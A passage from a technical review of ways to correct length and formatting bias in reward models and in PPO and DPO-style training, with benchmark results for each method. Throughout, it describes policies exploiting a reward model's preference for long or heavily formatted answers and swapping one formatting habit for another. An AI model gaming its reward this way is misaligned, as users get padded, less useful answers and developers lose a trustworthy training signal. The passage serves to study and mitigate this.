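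Calibration achieved this for one reward model, GRM, whose accuracy fell from 86.7% to 69.5% on easy comparisons and rose from 45.7% to 67.0% on hard ones. For the other, FsfairX, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on easy comparisons and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on hard ones. Calibration had replaced its bias towards elaborate answers with a bias against them. Its overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the reversal.

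Like style control, calibration can overcorrect because subtracting the curve also removes any real quality that comes with length. The curve also pools answers to different prompts, so it needs the same per-prompt adjustment as ODIN's correlation term. Another precaution is to subtract only part of the curve, choosing the share that makes accuracy on easy and hard comparisons most similar.

### Fitting a curved relation during training

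Zhao and colleagues retrain the reward model using a learned curve that relates score to length. They first train an ordinary reward model, which has the length bias. Next, they train a small neural network to predict that model's scores from only the number of tokens in the answer, so its predictions capture only what length can explain. Finally, they retrain the reward model with the usual ranking loss plus a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the network's predictions. They alternate between training the two models, eight steps at a time, because the length bias changes as the reward model improves.

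In their data, reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A constant penalty per token cannot match this shape. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.01 per token would cancel the bias in answers of up to 100 tokens, but it would deduct 3 points from a 300-token answer that had gained only 1 from its length.

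The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The accuracy columns split the test pairs by which answer people preferred. The last two columns describe the answers each reward model chose from sets of eight, with the SFT model as the opponent.

| Reward model | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred | Length-controlled win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
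| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |

Bias fitting reduced the gap between the two groups from 24 points to 8 on Qwen and from 33 points to 3 on Gemma2-9B. Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling by 0.4 points on Qwen and rising by 0.9 on Gemma. Zhao and colleagues also used the reward models to relabel 8,000 preference pairs for DPO. The Qwen policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%, and its average answer shrank from 254 tokens to 174.

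These answers are short by current standards, and the published curves end at around 300 tokens. The relation could differ in answers of 1,000 tokens, so a developer would have to refit it.

### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

The methods above apply the same rule to every prompt. A request to explain photosynthesis to a beginner may deserve a long answer, while a question about the capital of Peru does not. Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), the method that Bu and colleagues propose, keeps ODIN's length head and adds a third head that reads only the prompt:

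$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

The weight $w(x)$ sets how much length counts for prompt x. Suppose a long answer scores 0.5 for quality and 0.8 for length, and a short one scores 0.7 and 0.2. With a weight of 0.1, the short answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58, but with a weight of 0.6, the long one wins by 0.98 to 0.82. All three heads train together on the same preference pairs, so adding the method to a finished reward model requires further training. The method adds only 0.75% to the time needed to score an answer.

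Bu and colleagues compared the methods on web questions, with reward models built on Vicuna-7B. GPT-4o compared the other policies with the one trained with the standard reward model, and some comparisons were ties. The SFT model's average answer length was 198.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, longer preferred | Errors, shorter preferred | Policy's answer length | Policy's wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
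| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | — |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

Balancing and ODIN corrected many errors on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, but introduced more on pairs where they preferred the longer one. ALBM made a smaller correction and had the best accuracy. It was also the only correction whose policy won more often than it lost.

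ALBM's advantage over an uncorrected reward model is less consistent than it appears in this table. In four further tests, on two other datasets and two other base models, ALBM was more accurate than the standard reward model in only one, though it beat balancing and ODIN in all four. It is therefore better described as a way to correct for length while losing less accuracy than those two methods, rather than as a way to improve accuracy.

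ALBM's rewards had almost no correlation with length (−0.02), but ALBM still made more errors when the shorter answer was preferred. This could be because training exploited the loophole in the correlation term, although other explanations are possible.

The paper calls pairs "length-sensitive" when people preferred the longer answer and "length-neutral" when they preferred the shorter one. These terms describe the outcome of a comparison, so the results do not directly show that ALBM recognises which prompts need detail. An experiment on four categories of Reddit questions, including cooking and legal advice, provides more relevant evidence. Bu and colleagues lengthened one answer in each pair and shortened the other, then measured how much accuracy changed. ALBM relied more on length in the categories where human ratings correlated more with length. But the prompt head learns from the same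 human labels as the rest of the model, so if labellers reward padding on legal questions, it will learn to treat legal questions as needing length.

### Editing the reward model's activations

Some corrections change a reward model's activations while it scores an answer, without retraining it. One projects out a verbosity direction, and two methods from 2026 make more selective edits.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They had a language model write 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in markdown and one in plain text, and compared how active each feature was in the two versions. To find features consistently more active in markdown, they divided each feature's average difference by its variability and took the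 ten with the highest scores. When the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets these features to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest.

This raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, while preserving overall performance. Most of the formatting features were in the first few layers of the network, which makes sense because formatting marks such as asterisks are directly visible in the text.

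SteerRM needs an autoencoder that reproduces the reward model's activations well. Sun and colleagues used a public one trained on the original Llama model, and it did this only in the first ten layers. Even there, rebuilding the activations shifted rewards by 0.65 to 1.14 on average before any feature was removed. This shift adds noise only if it differs between answers. SteerRM also targets markdown, so it is unlikely to correct a preference for long plain text.

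*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* proposes CIRM, a method that edits individual neurons. The researchers measured how each neuron's activation correlated with five features of an answer: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fixed the most strongly correlated neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values, so that their activations no longer varied between answers.

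In one example, the prompt asks why leaves change colour in autumn. A long answer with bold text refers to a made-up "autumn hormone", while a short plain one correctly explains the loss of chlorophyll. FsfairX scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.031 against −3.047. With CIRM, the correct answer scored higher, at −3.063 against −3.125.

The overall effect on FsfairX was small. The table compares it with calibration and a penalty of 0.001 per character. The researchers used each version to label answers for DPO, then compared the resulting Llama 3 8B policies with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

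| Correction to FsfairX | Easy | Hard | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| Calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

On FsfairX, CIRM slightly improved both the raw and length-controlled win rates, but it shortened answers by only 1% and did not improve accuracy on hard comparisons. The search for the best settings had selected only about 1,900 neurons in FsfairX, compared with 21,000 in GRM, where accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 1.9 points. The researchers present the lack of a trade-off as CIRM's main advantage, but on FsfairX the trade-off may be absent because the method changed so little. Calibration and the length penalty both shortened answers by about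 a fifth and raised the length-controlled win rate more than CIRM did, but lowered the raw win rate by 3 points.

Both methods suppress the chosen features in every answer, including answers that need them. BiasReducer (September 2026) is adaptive, so in principle it could avoid this by varying the correction from case to case.

### Choosing a correction

No published comparison covers all of these methods on the same reward model, so the choice depends mainly on what the developer can change.

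A developer who has the preference pairs and can retrain should start by balancing them and adding random pairs, because both steps take little effort and neither changes the training code. If accuracy then falls almost to chance, as it did on web questions, the labels probably contain little that the reward model can learn except length, so better labels would help more than another correction. If the length bias remains after balancing, as it did in dialogue, bias fitting has the best recent evidence. For bold text and lists, the two-head method with sorted batches is the better choice. Counterfactual pairs are worth making mainly when the data has too few examples of good short answers, and people need to check a sample of the new labels.

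Calibration is the easiest option for a developer who can't afford to retrain the reward model. It needs only scores and lengths, so it works even for a reward model behind a commercial interface. Editing activations requires the model's weights, and SteerRM also requires an autoencoder for the same base model. These methods suit a developer who wants to reduce a formatting bias without changing how length affects the score.

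A uniform correction is risky if some prompts need long answers. ALBM is designed for this case but requires retraining. Fitting a separate calibration curve for each type of request, such as factual questions, tutorials and code, is simpler but needs enough scored answers of each type. In either case, the test set should include prompts for which the long answer is better.

A correction fitted to the SFT model's answers may also stop working once the policy starts writing answers of a different length. A calibration curve has no data beyond the longest answers used to fit it. The developer can score new samples from the policy at intervals during training, check whether reward still varies with length among answers to the same prompt, and refit the correction if it does.

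## Limiting length and formatting during policy training

A developer who cannot change the reward model can still reduce how much reward the policy gains from length, or train the policy to follow a length limit in the prompt. Neither change removes the reward model's bias, so the policy may still exploit it in other ways.

### Charging for each token in PPO

Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward:

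$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) + \left(1 - \frac{\text{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

N is the length answers should not exceed, and σ is a running average of the standard deviation of rewards in each batch, which keeps the penalty in proportion to the reward scale. With N = 200 and σ = 1, a 100-token answer gains 0.5 and a 300-token answer loses 0.5, so the longer answer needs a reward-model score 1.0 higher to tie. Each extra token lowers the reward by σ/N, or 0.005 here, even when the answer is shorter than N.

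They compared this penalty with three other changes to PPO. The first was the tripled KL penalty. The second, reward scaling, subtracts a running mean from each reward and divides the result by a running standard deviation. The third replaces answers above a length threshold with randomly chosen answers from the same batch, so that training never reinforces a very long answer. The table gives average length in tokens and the share of comparisons won against standard PPO, as judged by simulated annotators. "Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training.

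| Training | Web questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72, 44% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Long answers dropped | 127, 48% | Failed | Failed |

Every run that learned anything still produced longer answers than the SFT model. Every run also earned less reward than standard PPO, but the reward model favors longer answers, so lower reward doesn't mean the answers were worse, and win rates are more informative. On web questions, reward scaling shortened the average answer by 44% with no detectable loss in win rate. In dialogue, every change that worked lowered the win rate, although annotators biased toward longer answers would exaggerate the loss.

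Reward scaling may work largely by strengthening the KL penalty. Subtracting the same number from every reward does not change which answers are best, and dividing rewards by their standard deviation σ has the same effect on the PPO objective as multiplying the KL coefficient λ by σ. If σ is 2, scaling doubles the relative weight of the KL penalty.

Singhal and colleagues take the failed runs as evidence that PPO depends heavily on length. This explanation fits the web questions, where almost none of the reward gain remained when comparing outputs of equal length, so a length penalty would leave the policy little to learn. It fits the technical questions less well, because about half of the gain remained. The SFT model's technical answers were already close to the generation limit, so dropping long ones may have removed too much of each batch. A penalty that applied only above a threshold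 failed in similar ways, and stricter versions generally made convergence harder.

A developer should start with a weak length penalty and track the reward before the penalty is applied. If that reward stops rising even with a weak penalty, the reward model may be rewarding little besides length, in which case correcting the reward model or its training labels would help more than adjusting the penalty.

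Despite these failures, a model can learn while the length of its responses is controlled. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Qwen3-8B improved under a rescaled reward with almost no growth in length, though it was a much stronger starting model and was trained with GRPO instead of PPO.

### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty, so Park and colleagues put the penalty into the objective that DPO solves. They charge α for each token and repeat the derivation. The best policy now multiplies the SFT model's probability for an answer by $e^{(r-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. Solving for r and using it in the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

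$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l|x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function. The plus sign is correct for a penalty because, when the preferred answer is longer, the length term already accounts for part of the preference and leaves the policy less to learn from the pair. Suppose α is 0.01 and the policy does not yet favour either answer. Plain DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.5. With the length term, the weight falls to 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

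The sign is easy to get wrong. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) used this method as a baseline and reports having to reverse the sign of the published term. A developer can check an implementation by confirming that pairs with a longer preferred answer get smaller updates.

Park and colleagues tested the method on dialogue and Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B. It kept answers from running far outside the range of lengths in the preference data, though they were still slightly longer than the SFT model's. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rate rose slightly in dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The benefit was clearer between answers of similar length. Models trained with a low β and a length term wrote answers about as long as those from plain DPO with a high β, but their win rates were close to 20% higher in dialogue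 and 15% higher on summaries.

Those runs also had a higher KL divergence from the SFT model. The length term restrained length while leaving the policy free to change in other ways, which a stronger KL penalty cannot do. In dialogue, plain DPO peaked early, while the regularised run kept improving for two passes over the data. It finished with a higher win rate than plain DPO, answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

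The value of α needs tuning for each dataset. Park and colleagues used values between 0.005 and 0.1 for dialogue and between 0.05 and 0.5 for summaries, which are shorter and vary less in length. They note that the derivation works for any penalty. A developer could replace the token counts with the number of list items or bold phrases in each answer, but Park and colleagues tested only length.

### Averaging over tokens

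Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the SFT model from the objective and define an answer's reward as the policy's average log-probability per token:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y|x)$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \gamma)$, where γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's. In one of the paper's settings, β was 2.0 and γ was 1.6, so the preferred answer's average log-probability had to be more than 0.8 higher for the sigmoid to exceed 0.5.

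Dividing by length matters because log-probabilities are negative, so each extra token lowers an answer's total. Suppose a 100-token answer has a total of −120 and a 200-token answer has a total of −210. The longer answer has the lower total but the higher average per token, −1.05 against −1.2. If labellers preferred the longer answer, training on totals would have to raise its probability further just to make up for its length. Meng and colleagues argue that this overcompensation leads to long, degenerate text. When they removed the division, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 21.5% to 11.9% in one setting and from 32.1% to 19.1% in another.

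The division stops the objective from adding a length effect of its own, but it does not penalise long answers. The next table shows average length in characters and length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval for four starting models. "Base" models had only supervised fine-tuning on public data, while "instruct" models were finished chat models.

| Starting model | DPO | DPO with length term | SimPO |
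|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 1,477, 15.1% | 1,335, 17.4% | 1,868, 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 1,808, 26.8% | 1,784, 27.3% | 2,193, 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1,585, 18.2% | 1,529, 17.6% | 1,795, 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 1,883, 40.3% | 1,854, 41.1% | 1,825, 44.7% |

SimPO had the best win rate in all four settings, but its answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three of them. Meng and colleagues describe its exploitation of length as minimal because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. The Mistral instruct model is an exception, since its controlled rate was no higher than its raw rate of 34.8%. A controlled rate above the raw rate may also mean only that the answers were shorter than the baseline's.

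The length term shortened answers by only 1% to 10% in these tests, far less than in Park and colleagues' experiments. Meng and colleagues chose the term's settings for performance rather than brevity, which may explain the difference. Most of its gains in win rate are small enough that they could be due to chance.

SimPO compared better with DPO when the preference labels improved. Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama 3 instruct data with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than the one they had first used. SimPO and DPO then had the same raw win rate, 47.5%, but SimPO's answers were 11% shorter.

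Developers can also keep the SFT model as DPO's reference and divide the log ratios by response length. This raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% for the Mistral base model but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% for the instruct model. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since preferred answers were much longer than rejected ones in the base model's pairs but about the same length in the instruct model's. It is therefore worth checking the preference pairs for a length imbalance before changing the loss.

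Later accounts of SimPO do not settle how well it controls length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that dividing by length "naturally prevents length bias" but does not test this, and the lengths in the table are evidence against such a broad claim. It also warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO because nothing anchors the policy to the SFT model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) presents dividing by length as a way to make the reward rank answers as the policy's likelihoods do, which is a different aim from limiting length.

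### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues keep DPO's sum but take the same number of tokens from each answer. Their method, SamPO, counts the tokens in the shorter answer and draws that many at random from the longer one:

$$\text{margin} = \beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\frac{\pi(y_w^t|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w^t|x)} - \beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\frac{\pi(y_l^t|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l^t|x)}, \qquad |S_w|=|S_l|=\min(|y_w|,|y_l|)$$

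$S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sampled positions. In the earlier example with positive log ratios, DPO's margin was 0.70 when the preferred answer had 200 tokens and the rejected one 100. SamPO uses only 100 tokens of the preferred answer, so its expected margin is 0.20, the same as for two answers of equal length.

Lu and colleagues also considered averaging the log ratios and rescaling them by the mean length of the two answers. The rewards were about as free of length effects as with sampling, but averaging smoothed out the variation between tokens, so they chose sampling. However, sampling leaves part of the longer answer out of each update. If that answer is better because of one correct number, an update may not include it.

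They report gains of 5% to 12% over DPO and less verbosity on three models with 2.8 to 13 billion parameters. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* takes a related approach, rewriting the likelihood of an answer so that a preference for verbosity has less influence than the rest of the content. It reports that performance improved as outputs became shorter, especially on reasoning. The methods' developers produced both results, using models from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may differ on current models.

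Averaging and sampling correct only the algorithm's contribution to length. If the labels consistently favour longer answers, the policy can still learn that preference. The explicit length term counteracts both causes, but it can also shorten answers that labellers had good reason to want longer.

### Letting the user set the limit

All these methods assume that training should determine how long an answer should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many requests don't make the right length clear. A good answer to a question about a tennis player could be a few sentences on a phone or several pages in a report. The paper therefore trains models to obey a word limit in the prompt.

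Length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT) makes new preference pairs from existing ones. If the preferred answer has 180 words and the rejected one has 90, LIFT adds one copy of the prompt with a limit of 190 words, which both answers meet, and keeps the label. It adds another copy with a limit between the two lengths, such as 120 words, and reverses the label because the longer answer now exceeds the limit. If the preferred answer is already shorter, both copies keep the original label. The researchers made 5,954 new pairs from 3,200 examples and used DPO to train on the old and new pairs together.

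One test of whether models obey length limits used 802 AlpacaEval prompts, each with a maximum length added. The limit was the length of the shortest answer that three strong models of the time gave to that prompt, and any answer that exceeded it automatically lost its comparison.

| Model | Answers over the limit | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% |
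| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 10.2% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 70B with DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% |
| The same, with strongest length term tested | 45.0% | 7.7% |
| The same, with LIFT | 7.1% | 13.6% |

A length term makes answers shorter on average but does not teach the model to keep to a specific limit. When researchers cut the limits to a tenth of their original size, almost every answer from the ordinary DPO model was too long, and the model with the length term showed a similar trend. The LIFT model exceeded the limit in fewer than 10% of its answers at every limit tested.

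LIFT does not shorten responses without a length limit in the prompt, however. On such prompts, the LIFT version of Llama 2 70B averaged 220 words, slightly more than the DPO version's 211. The experiments worded the limit in only one way and tested only maximum limits, so they do not show whether the model would obey "keep it brief" or "write at least 100 words".

The violation rates for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus describe older models and should not be used as estimates for current ones. A team can repeat the test on its own model by adding length limits to a few hundred real prompts and counting the words in each answer. It should also record how far each answer exceeds the limit, because answers of 201 and 400 words both break a 200-word limit but affect the reader very differently.

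### Standing instructions from the developer

Developers can also give instructions about length in the system prompt. Claude 3's system prompt told the model to "give concise responses to very simple questions" and thorough ones to complex or open-ended questions. Such an instruction needs no training, and unlike a fixed penalty per token, it allows different lengths for different requests. But it doesn't remove the learned preference for length, and it works only as far as the model follows it.

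In 2024, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reported that there was no known systematic evaluation of such prompts. The AlpacaEval experiment by Dubois and colleagues gives some indirect evidence, since telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise lowered even its length-controlled win rate. A general request to be concise may therefore remove useful material as well as padding.

A developer can test a standing instruction about length by running the same prompts with and without it. The prompts should include questions that need one sentence and requests that need a long answer. A good instruction will shorten the answers to the questions and leave the length of the other answers mostly unchanged. The same comparison works for a formatting rule such as "use lists only for steps", except that the developer counts lists, bold text and headers instead of measuring length.

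### Signs that a limit has failed

A hard token cap cuts an answer off without making it concise. If the model was going to give its recommendation in the last paragraph, the user never sees it. Average length still falls, so a developer should also count the answers that reach the cap and those that end mid-sentence. Tracking these counts during training shows whether the policy is learning to finish sooner or just running into the limit.

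Lost detail is harder to detect. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, a strong length term lowered Llama 2 70B's score on the maths, coding and reasoning questions in MT-Bench from 5.30 to 3.53 out of 10. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and Meng and colleagues found almost no change in MT-Bench scores when they used the same method on smaller models. Still, a drop this large is a reason to check the shortened answers for missing steps.

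Preference training can also damage reasoning for reasons unrelated to the length limit. In Meng and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 68.7% of grade-school maths problems before preference training, 49.8% after plain DPO, 43.9% after DPO with the length term, and 50.7% after SimPO, so most of the loss came with plain DPO. In a later run, adding supervised training on the preferred answers to SimPO raised its maths score from 55.7% to 64.1% but cut its length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. A developer who compares a length-controlled policy only with the SFT model may blame the length control for losses that plain DPO would also have caused.

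One format may also replace another, since a penalty on tokens does not affect a preference for structure. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not stop models from exploiting features other than length. In an example from the SimPO paper, models were asked how to tell real interest in a conversation from politeness. The DPO model gave a flat numbered list, while the SimPO model gave nested bullets under numbered headings. Meng and colleagues consider the second answer clearer, and it may be, but it contains more formatting. Bans on formatting may have similar side effects, such as the dashes and colons described in *The Last Fingerprint*. Every formatting count should therefore be repeated after a change to the length reward, even if the average length is now right.

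A uniform penalty is also weakest where padding is easiest to recognise. With N = 200 and σ = 1, an answer that names the capital of Peru in 60 tokens instead of 10 loses only 0.25, while a complete 600-token tutorial loses 1.5 compared with a 300-token version that leaves out half the steps. The penalty therefore pushes the policy harder to cut needed steps from the tutorial than to cut padding from the short answer.

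Setting N separately for each prompt would reverse this. With N = 20 for the question about Peru, the 50 extra tokens add 2.5 to the penalty, while with N = 600 for the tutorial, omitting half of it reduces the penalty by only 0.5. N could be roughly the average length of the SFT model's answers to the prompt, if that model does not already pad its answers. Singhal and colleagues did not test a per-prompt N, so a developer would need to check that training still converges and that answers to prompts needing detail remain complete.
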